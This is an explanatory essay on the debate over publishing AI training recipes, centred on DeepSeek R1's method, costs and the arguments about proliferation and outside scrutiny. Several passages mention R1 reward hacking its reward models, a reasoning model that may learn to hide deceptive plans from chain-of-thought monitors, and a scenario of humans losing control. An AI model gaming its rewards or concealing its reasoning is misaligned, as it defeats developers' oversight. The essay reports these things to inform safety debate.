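# How AI safety researchers judge the publication of detailed training recipes

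## What a training recipe is and what DeepSeek published

A training recipe is a published account of how a developer trained an AI model, detailed enough to help others imitate it. It gives the stages of training, the algorithm, the rewards, the settings and the kinds of data. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model that scored close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. It also published a paper on how it had trained the model. Anyone could download R1, read the paper and try the method on another model. By 25 January a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had posted its own small-scale attempt at the method (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*).

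AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should publish detailed training recipes. Some hold that recipes speed up capability proliferation, the spread of an ability from a few developers to many actors. They argue that this shortens the safety margin, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing at a developer that guards it and becoming freely available. Others hold that without recipes, nobody outside the companies can check, reproduce or do safety research on what the companies build. A third group would publish some parts and withhold others. Most of the public argument concerns the downloadable model, which people often conflate with the written method. A download provides one finished system, while the method can be applied to future models.

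### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, they produce a base model by training a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, and anyone who has the file of those numbers can run the model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model under R1, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in Nature. A base model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions.

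The second phase, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on chosen prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a chat assistant, the score commonly comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

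A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. DeepSeek trained its model to do this using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't need the second network wherever a program can check the answer. The model writes several complete attempts at a mathematics problem with a known solution. Software compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable, and the process repeats thousands of times. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but if attempts that check earlier steps come out right more often, checking becomes more common. The method needs answers that a program can verify, so DeepSeek's training problems left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine.

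### What a developer can release

An AI company can release five things, each with different uses. With the weights, an outsider can run the model on private hardware, test it without the developer's permission, and fine-tune it for purposes the developer never intended. The weights don't show how the developer produced them. A recipe contains no model to run, but an outsider with a base model, some problems to train on and enough computing power can use it to attempt a similar result. Readers can also use it to judge whether the method has weaknesses.

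Training code saves anyone copying the method a good deal of engineering and specifies details that a written description leaves vague. Training data lets outsiders see what the model learned from, including whether test questions slipped in. With both the code and the data, they can run the training again. Evaluation results show how the model did on the developer's own tests, including tests of harmful behaviour, but readers cannot check those results without the weights or some other access to the model.

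### How DeepSeek trained R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. It trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint that DeepSeek revised in January 2026, gives the settings. Each training step used 32 problems and 16 attempts at each. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated markers. The algorithm, GRPO, compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group of 16. Training ran for 10,400 steps. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination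 (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

DeepSeek used no reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that, in large-scale training, the model finds ways to score well with a reward model without doing what the developer wants. This failure is known as reward hacking.

R1-Zero solved problems well but was unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and its narrow training left it weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of worked examples, which it calls cold-start data. The company had R1-Zero produce several chains of thought for each prompt, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and used the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 to tidy the language. Human annotators rewrote some chains in a conversational style, a language model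 produced more in the same style, and people checked the output. The motive was mainly commercial, because users prefer a model that reasons in the first person. DeepSeek concedes in the Nature supplement that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since the vivid reasoning mostly reflects choices by its own engineers. This is a reason for caution in treating R1's chains of thought as evidence of how the model works.

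After fine-tuning on these examples, DeepSeek ran the first round of reinforcement learning with nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero. It added one reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This reward reduced performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable.

Next the company built its large fine-tuning set. It sampled several answers to each prompt from the model at that stage and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This yielded about 600,000 reasoning samples. The company added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them from the set it had used for V3. The exact total is 804,745, of which 395,285 concern mathematics and 211,129 code. According to the supplement, DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the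 new set, in two to three passes. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the checkpoint that the first round of reinforcement learning produced. The training code would show which account is correct, but DeepSeek did not publish it.

The second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and mixed reasoning problems with general requests. Problems with checkable answers kept their rule-based rewards. For the rest, DeepSeek used two reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. In one experiment in the supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's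 results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek designed this last round partly to make the model less harmful. Someone who wants to reproduce only the reasoning can leave the round out, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. For comparison, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps. That model solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME problems, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6 per cent. At this scale, training on a strong model's outputs worked better than applying the method that had produced the strong model, and it took much less compute.

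DeepSeek also described what failed. In early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, because they began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Rewarding individual reasoning steps led to reward hacking and required extra computation. A search method borrowed from the Go program AlphaGo did not scale, because a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. An imitator who reads this can skip several expensive experiments.

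### What DeepSeek withheld and what it added later

The supplement lists what DeepSeek released: the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, code for running them, usage guidelines and a sample of data. The list does not include the training code or the full datasets. DeepSeek describes each module of its reinforcement learning software over about two pages, but readers would have to write the code themselves.

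The gap between what DeepSeek published and a complete recipe was wider in January 2025. Within two weeks of the release, Mercer and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute wrote that DeepSeek had shared more than usual about the training process, but they found the lack of detail about the data frustrating. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most downloadable models, had already begun a project to rebuild the missing components openly.

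The Nature version of September 2025 filled in part of this. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to the referees by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data, and adding material on safety. The supplement also gave the training cost for the first time. The new version states that the reinforcement learning used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The supplement names Codeforces and AtCoder as two of the sources of contest problems, explains how DeepSeek generated test cases for them, and prints several of the prompts DeepSeek used to clean and grade data. The safety evaluation is about ten pages long and covers standard benchmarks, an in-house test set, several languages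 and attempts to bypass the model's refusals.

The revised preprint of January 2026 puts the learning rates, group sizes and step counts in its main text. It also reports an AIME score of 77.9 per cent for R1-Zero, up from the 71.0 per cent that Mercer and colleagues had copied from the first version.

Outsiders can reconstruct much of the post-training data that DeepSeek withheld, but not the text used to train V3-Base. The post-training problems come from familiar kinds of exams and contests, and the released models can write the solutions. Hugging Face planned to extract its own set of reasoning samples from R1. The V3-Base text runs to 14.8 trillion tokens, which no one can recover from the model's weights. Withholding it considerably hampers auditors but does little to stop imitators, who can start from another base model. DeepSeek states that it removed about six million texts from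 the mathematics data alone because they overlapped with test questions. It denies that R1 copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers those models had written. Nobody outside the company can check these statements directly against the data.

### From closed to fully open

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) sort model releases into three levels. Developers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini offer them through hosted services and publish technical reports but no weights. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma release files that anyone can run and fine-tune, but generally keep the exact pretraining data, its order and the complete training state private. At the third level, which includes OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), developers also release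 training code, configurations, checkpoints and data mixtures that others can reconstruct.

Luo and colleagues call this third level "open-recipe". The usual name, "fully open", is less confusing, because R1 came with a recipe but doesn't reach the third level. R1 is an open-weight model with an unusually full recipe. It is more open than a release of weights alone and less open than OLMo, and the three-level scale has no name for that position.

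The term "open source" doesn't help classify a model either. DeepSeek applies it to V3 without having released the training data, while Mercer and colleagues say R1 isn't open source because its training data is unreleased. *K2-Horizon* (2026) has "open source" in its title but counts one of its models among the "open-weight" ones in its comparisons. Both terms can be true of one model, but only "open-weight" makes clear what a reader can expect.

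Full openness lets outsiders run experiments that R1's release doesn't. Luo and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch and varied the order of its training data. The resulting difference persisted after fine-tuning. Such a test requires control of the whole pipeline, which access to finished weights doesn't provide. Even a fully open model can be expensive to retrain. Luo and colleagues put the computing cost of their own best model at about $6,900, and estimate that repeating SmolLM3-3B, another small and fully open model, would cost $719,000. Their model performs roughly on par with Qwen2.5-1.5B, far below R1.

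### How detailed the 2026 reports are

DeepSeek has kept publishing engineering details. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) accompanies two open-weight models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and has some seventeen pages on architecture and computing infrastructure. These pages include the equations for a new way of connecting the network's layers and the number of iterations (20) in one normalising step. DeepSeek refers the reader to its V3 report for settings not given here, so anyone copying the recipe also needs the earlier reports in the series.

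The post-training recipe differs from R1's. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks (where a model takes actions over many steps) and instruction following. It trains each specialist with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning using GRPO, the algorithm from R1. A single model then learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. The report describes this pipeline in about five pages.

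The paper gives much less detail about data. DeepSeek states the amount, 33 trillion tokens for the larger model and 32 trillion for the smaller, but the section on how it constructed the data is at most a page long. The table of contents has no heading for safety testing, though the Nature supplement on R1 had a section on it. Peer review seems to have led DeepSeek to disclose safety testing in a way it does not by default.

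Other Chinese developers also release strong open-weight models. DeepSeek reports that the larger version of V4 performs about as well as Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on public tests of agent tasks. Luo and colleagues, writing in August 2026, cite Alibaba's Qwen family among the models released with open weights but without the exact pretraining data. Based on general benchmarks, DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best closed models in reasoning by roughly three to six months. The safety margin, however, concerns particular dangerous capabilities, which may spread faster or more slowly than mathematical ability. DeepSeek's estimate also covers the finished model and doesn't isolate how much published recipes contributed to it.

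## The case that recipes spread dangerous capabilities

The argument that published recipes are dangerous took its current form within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1. In January 2025, Jack Clark wrote in issue 397 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that DeepSeek had made AI proliferation certain. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private, so he was also writing about a competitor.

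After DeepSeek released R1, Clark wrote that "AI capabilities worldwide just took a one-way ratchet forward." He was most struck that DeepSeek had needed just 800,000 samples to turn a model such as Llama-70B into a strong reasoner. He concluded that controlling chips and electricity is not enough to control the technology, because anyone who can read enough of a reasoning model's chains of thought can use them to train another reasoning model. OpenAI had made this harder by hiding its models' chains of thought, but R1 displays them and anyone can run it.

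That sentence is about the weights. Clark turns to the recipe in the next one, adding that DeepSeek also published the method for applying reinforcement learning to any model, so people can generate their own samples. He points to a YouTube video in which someone applies the method to a Llama model. The two routes complement each other. Copying from R1 is easy, but the copy tends to perform worse. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems, about seven points more than the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by a teacher model's ability, but it needs a good base model and more computing power. Summing up his argument a month later, Clark wrote that proliferation was guaranteed because new reasoning datasets were easy to make, but he never wrote that DeepSeek should have withheld the paper.

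### What the step from V3 to R1 cost

In *On DeepSeek's r1*, an essay in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz turns the same observation into the rule B→R, which means that if a base model B exists, someone can quickly and cheaply make the reasoning version R. He qualifies this by noting that DeepSeek held back a few implementation details and that he is looking a year or two ahead. If the rule holds, a company that releases a base model also releases, in effect, the reasoning model that others will make from it. Tests that find the base model harmless would then not show that its weights are safe to publish.

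Cost figures help test the claim that published recipes let others reproduce capabilities cheaply. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and cites analysts who put DeepSeek's spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. DeepSeek at first gave no figure for the step from V3 to R1. Mowshowitz got an estimate of $2–3 million from Claude and thought it reasonable. He reckoned that applying the same step to Claude Sonnet might cost $4–6 million, or perhaps double that.

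The figure DeepSeek published in September 2025 was much lower. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours (512 chips running for about eight days), R1 took 41,000, and making the fine-tuning data took 5,000. By that count, Mowshowitz's estimate was seven to ten times too high, and the lower cost strengthens his argument. The total is about 5 per cent of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final run.

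The $294,000 covers only chip time for three items. It excludes the base model, on which Scientific American reports DeepSeek spent about $6 million, and the trials DeepSeek ran on other chips with a 30-billion-parameter model before scaling up. It also excludes salaries, annotators and software development. However, an imitator who takes example chains of thought from the published R1-Zero can skip training that model, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the $294,000. The imitator would still need competent engineers and a strong base model, since DeepSeek's early failures with small models show that the recipe doesn't work on every base model.

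Mowshowitz, too, is mainly attacking open weights, so the argument against recipes has to be built from his premises. He thanks DeepSeek for its account of what failed and wishes more developers would write one, although few parts of a recipe save an imitator more money. If B→R became true because DeepSeek explained the method, then the explanation raised the risk of every capable base model already on the internet, including those released before anyone outside a few companies knew the method. Publishing another set of weights would have had that effect only through distillation.

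### Misuse by people with few resources

A small group might use a published recipe to make a freely available model better at something harmful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training methods may deserve particular attention because they are cheap and fairly simple to apply, so a small team or even one person could strengthen a public base model without paying for a full training run. DeepSeek acknowledges that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable, and that further fine-tuning can undo a public model's safety protections. Those warnings concern released weights, whereas someone applying the recipe to a base model would have no protections to undo.

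One reply is that this group doesn't need the recipe, because it can download R1 and remove the refusals, which Mowshowitz calls trivial. The recipe matters to them only if it lets them train a dangerous skill that the downloadable models lack. Its method, reinforcement learning, works best where a program can check the answers, and no program can tell whether a new pathogen would spread between people. DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge, though it also imagines future systems that check their results with real chemical or biological reagents.

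The misuse argument is considerably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because software can easily check whether an attack on a test machine succeeded, just as it can check answers to the mathematics problems DeepSeek used. Even so, Mowshowitz did not base his case on immediate misuse of R1. He guessed that society would muddle through, and thought the models of January 2025 were not yet capable enough to cause the harms he feared most. That reassurance weakens as base models improve, since the recipe will work on the better models too.

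### More developers at the frontier

The second harm is that openness can make it harder for developers to take safety precautions, which can happen without anyone misusing a recipe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), well before reasoning models existed. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, but worried about its effects around the time advanced AI arrives. If the leading developers share their science and source code, their rivals stay close behind, and a developer with a narrow lead can't adopt a safety measure that slows its work or reduces performance without being overtaken. He made an exception for openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, which he thought was probably good in both the short and long run.

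A recipe fits this argument better than weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a thief can use a stolen model at once, but can apply a stolen method to successive generations of models. They conclude that some methods have more strategic value than any single model, and cite DeepSeek as a company that used better methods to make up for weaker hardware. Mowshowitz takes the competition argument further than Bostrom did. He expects that once enough people have sufficiently capable systems, each will feel pressure to hand more decisions to AI for fear of falling behind, until humans no longer control the outcome. He is discussing released models, but a method that lets more organisations produce such models adds to the same pressure.

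However, a recipe is useless to someone who can't carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that doing so takes computing power, data and engineering talent, although a thief without them could sell the method to someone who has them. Mowshowitz makes the same point about R1, in response to the writer Patrick McKenzie. McKenzie suggested that ten thousand companies could now draw up a plan for a model of their own, and that the time when only about five labs mattered was probably over. Mowshowitz replied that at least 9,900 of those companies shouldn't try. In his view, such a project needs the right five engineers with 95 very good ones behind them, and Meta had spent far more than DeepSeek for a worse result.

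This is a good answer to the fear of ten thousand new laboratories, but not to Bostrom's argument, which requires only a few more serious competitors. Even Mowshowitz's count allows for up to a hundred.

### Faster progress at the companies already ahead

The companies best able to use a published method already have the strongest base models, the most chips, and engineers who can try a new idea the same week. If the R1 paper helped them, dangerous capabilities will appear sooner everywhere, and there will be less time to work out how to make the systems safe. Restricting downloads of model weights wouldn't prevent this, because these companies don't need anyone else's weights.

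The evidence for this harm is thin. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired in some way by R1. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, said researchers were applying R1's methods to fields beyond mathematics and programming. Both were describing the wider research community, which publishes its work, and neither said what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic took from the R1 paper. OpenAI had released a reasoning model before DeepSeek did, so the paper could at most have confirmed or refined what OpenAI's engineers already knew, while companies just behind the leaders had more to learn from it.

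Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers both published and unpublished improvements, so it does not show how much publication contributed.

### Why nobody can withdraw a recipe

"Once the weights of a model are released, you cannot undo that," Mowshowitz writes. Other people have copies that the developer cannot reach. He adds that if governments later decided they had to intervene, the reasonable points of control would be gone and they would have to use unreasonable ones.

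A recipe is even harder to withdraw than weights. R1's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that somebody has to store, while the main idea of its recipe, rewarding attempts whose answers are verified as correct, fits in a sentence. An engineer who has used the method once will remember it, so deleting the paper would achieve nothing. DeepSeek has since revised its preprint and could add detail, but it could not withdraw what it had already disclosed.

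Recipes lose their value over time, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life. A method stops giving its owner an advantage once a better one replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. This is the most serious objection to treating publication as irreversible harm, because publication, though permanent, changes little if another group would have found the method within a few months. DeepSeek came close to o1 without a recipe from OpenAI, which suggests that secrecy doesn't protect a method for long.

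The counter-evidence comes from attempts to guess how o1 worked. Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Sasha Rush, who says that outsiders had considered four possibilities of increasing difficulty. The easiest, guessing answers and checking them, turned out to be enough for R1. Before the paper, a laboratory might have spent months on the other three. The paper provided very little information, which was useful mainly for ruling out approaches.

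### Guarding a method against theft

Recipes are also hard to keep secret, even when a developer wants to. The RAND study covers theft and leaks, and takes no position on which methods developers should publish. It takes a framework that RAND built in 2024 for protecting weights and applies it to methods. Its evidence comes from a review of published work and from twenty experts, of whom ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely.

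A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers and monitor the data leaving them, but a training method is scattered across source code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. The authors describe four properties that affect how easily a method leaks: how short it is, how many employees need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A short idea spreads more easily than tens of thousands of lines of code, and a method that more employees need offers more opportunities for theft. The authors say outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer the concept of reasoning models, for example. Valuable methods can leak easily too, since some of the most important ideas are among the shortest. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have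 leaked through an overheard phone call.

One paper lists 44 ways to steal a method, six of which apply to methods but not to model weights. The experts worried most about people, because employees reveal details in casual talk, at social events and in conference presentations. The experts thought several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, were feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, a single person with a few days and $1,000.

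The study sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The central measure is compartmentalisation, dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, divided networks and programmes against insider threats. At the fourth and fifth levels, staff work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. According to the study, these levels would probably change how a company works, and some of the measures may require government help.

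Opponents of publishing recipes can point out that DeepSeek gave away for free what a rival would need a top-level security programme to protect, while supporters can point out that such protection is expensive and there are many ways around it. The study describes the balance of good and harm from spreading broadly useful methods as "highly contested". It suggests that leading companies are unlikely to keep their methods to themselves for long at the security levels they can comfortably afford. A delay of some months might still be worthwhile, depending on what people do with the time.

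### Restricting the research itself

Clark, Mowshowitz and the RAND authors all stop short of telling developers to withhold recipes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, has gone much further. In 2018 it announced that it would keep its research results internal unless it explicitly decided to publish them. It imposed this restraint on itself because it feared its work might speed up AI development. From mid-2023, as it explains in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI shifted its focus towards policy and public communication, and its technical governance team has since proposed restraint for everyone.

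The first version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article VIII* of the draft creates a category called Restricted Research, which covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI development more efficient. *Article II* defines those methods to include reinforcement learning algorithms, data generation and post-training, but not prompting. Nearly everything new in R1's recipe would seem to count under these definitions. *Article IX* would have each country set up an agency to penalise people who conduct such research.

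In November 2025 the team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Training runs between the two thresholds could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat a novel algorithm as a sign of forbidden research.

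Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement should restrict ideas as well as chips, because a limit on computing power stops working if training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Eventually consumer computers would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals about two years of ordinary progress.

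The proposal would therefore act before publication, since Article IX penalizes the research itself and developers barred from that research would have no new recipes to publish. Scher and colleagues do cite the American government's existing limits on publishing nuclear research as a precedent. No treaty could undo DeepSeek's disclosures, but this one would forbid most of the training runs in which people might use them at scale.

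How reasonable this looks depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that the political will for their plan doesn't exist. They repeated the point about political will when the agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

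Even if these researchers are right about the danger, restricting recipes is difficult in practice because the same method can make models both more capable and safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, made language models far more useful and also better behaved. DeepSeek used the same algorithm to teach R1 mathematics and to train it to avoid harmful answers. A rule that stopped the first use would need a careful exception to allow the second.

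## The case that recipes make outside scrutiny possible

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, told the journal's reporter Elizabeth Gibney when it came out in September 2025 that the field needs a norm of sharing much of the process publicly. Without one, he said, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not." R1's weights had already been public for nearly eight months and had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, so his point was that outsiders need details of the training recipe as well.

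Suppose a tester wants to know whether a reasoning model plans to deceive its users, reads thousands of its chains of thought and finds nothing suspicious. That is reassuring if the developer didn't reward or penalise the chains of thought during training. If the developer penalised suspicious ones, the model may only have learned not to write such plans down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) mentions research on how training a system on a monitor's scores can make its chain of thought less reliable. The tester can't tell from the weights whether a model was trained this way, but DeepSeek's paper describes some of R1's training. The company rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language and later trained it with a safety reward, so a harmless-looking chain of thought from R1 deserves some caution.

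Four arguments support Tunstall's view, and they don't stand or fall together.

### Checking what a developer claims

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. Whether it did matters for safety as well as commercial fairness. If R1's ability came from copying, a company could slow its imitators by hiding its models' chains of thought, but hiding them would achieve much less if reinforcement learning alone can produce that ability.

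DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's examples. Outsiders could not check this against its data, but other laboratories could try the published method. Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure the denial was true, but he took the replication attempts as evidence that the recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that the method needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. If the right answer is among the model's fifteen most probable answers, training can move it to the top. V3-Base already guessed well, perhaps partly because its web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The recipe therefore settled less than Tunstall's remark might suggest, because it moved the dispute from R1's reasoning examples to V3-Base's unreleased training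 data.

Publication also lets outsiders criticise the work. The referees' comments led DeepSeek to describe its model in less human terms. After the paper appeared, another researcher published a critical review of the study's methods, ethical governance and scientific claims. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* explains that the researcher wanted to ask what standards should apply when companies present large models as scientific achievements. OpenAI published no comparably detailed account of how it trained o1, so nobody could review that work in the same way.

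### Finding the training step behind a behaviour

A model's weights combine the effects of every step in its training. Someone who had only R1's weights might think the model had developed its habit of reasoning in the first person by itself. The recipe shows that DeepSeek's annotators wrote the style into the training examples because users liked it.

Researchers can use a recipe to guess which training step caused a behaviour, but to test the guess they need copies of the model from before and after that step. DeepSeek released R1-Zero alongside R1, which allows one such comparison, although the two models differ in several ways at once. Ai2, the nonprofit institute that builds the Olmo models, made many more possible in November 2025, when it released *Olmo 3* with checkpoints from every major stage of pretraining and post-training. Researchers can look for a behaviour in each checkpoint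 and find the stage where it first appears. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, covers seven points in the training of the 32-billion-parameter version, starting with the untrained network.

Ai2 also runs OlmoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data matching the text of an answer. The paper *Olmo 3* (2025) claims that tracing reasoning back to training data opens up research that no other reasoning model permits. Ai2 goes too far when it tells users in its announcement that they can see why the model behaves as it does. A matching passage shows where the model may have learned a phrase, but confirming this would require training the model again without the passage.

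### Safety research outside the large companies

EleutherAI, a nonprofit, began in 2020 as an online group trying to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It considers language models promising and potentially dangerous, and objects to leaving decisions about them to the employees of a few companies. It argues that independent researchers must be able to study the models. In 2023 it released the Pythia models with their checkpoints and the order of their training data, so that others could study the training process.

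A safety researcher who wants to examine DeepSeek's R1 can download it. With the recipe, the researcher can also change one reward, train a model and see what happens. Such an experiment could test whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also becomes less honest elsewhere. If the only published methods are several years old, the results may not apply to the models companies now sell.

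Cost limits who can do this. Ai2 improved its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by continuing reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. For smaller budgets, Ai2 offers Olmo 3-RL Zero, a set of seven-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with separate checkpoints for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Ai2 says this direct approach is possible because the base model had already seen written-out reasoning during pretraining, so findings from these models may not carry over to DeepSeek's R1.

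Published recipes also appeal to researchers who want to work independently of developers. In a statement published on the US Senate's website, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of their models. Her main subject was training data. Anyone can search EleutherAI's data to check whether a model is repeating text it was trained on or producing something new, but outsiders can't do this for a closed developer's models.

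### A warning about closed models

Outsiders know little about how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their reasoning models. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the R1 paper offered an "up-close look" at the training of a high-performance model. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, so it was reasonable to guess that OpenAI had used similar methods and met similar problems. Testers of closed models could look for the reward hacking and language mixing that DeepSeek reported.

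Publishing the method's cost gave governments a warning. Before DeepSeek released its figures, they could see that o1 existed but had no good way to tell how cheaply someone could turn a base model into a reasoning model. By those figures, the step is small enough that a rule covering only the largest training runs would not apply to it.

This argument depends on an inference that could fail, because two companies can reach similar results by different methods. DeepSeek gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through possible continuations, but a richer company may have made either work. The warning also goes out of date. DeepSeek trained V4 with a different pipeline, so developers need to keep publishing for outsiders to know about current methods.

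### The International AI Safety Reports

A group of 96 experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They finished on 5 December 2024, before R1 existed, and only Bengio's introductory note mentions R1. Their chapter on openness deals mainly with weights and includes a seven-level scale, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to fully open ones.

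The experts write that many of the risks of open release come from the weights, while the full benefits require training data, code and documentation as well. This strongly supports the case for publishing recipes, since it places much of the danger in the weights and much of the benefit in the other materials. The experts also state that in general, the more open a model is, "the greater the benefit for innovation and safety oversight".

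But this is not an endorsement. The experts recommend no policies, and they warn that full openness makes it easy to bypass a model's safety restrictions. They also do not discuss the danger Clark described weeks later, that people can apply a published method to any capable base model.

Copyright helps explain why developers describe their training methods more readily than their data. Researchers who know a model's data sources can estimate much more easily whether it will produce biased or private information, but developers fear that disclosing those sources will lead to lawsuits. Describing rewards and training stages carries less of that legal risk.

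Later editions are more guarded. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) says that openness can support transparency but makes it harder to control how people modify and use models. The 2026 edition says that data, code, evaluation tools and documentation offer "additional benefits" beyond the weights because they help others understand and adapt a model, but that sentence no longer mentions safety oversight. The updated scale puts R1 on the same level as Meta's Llama 4. Like the three-level scale of Luo and colleagues, it has no level for open weights with a detailed recipe.

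### What builders of open models want and what they gain

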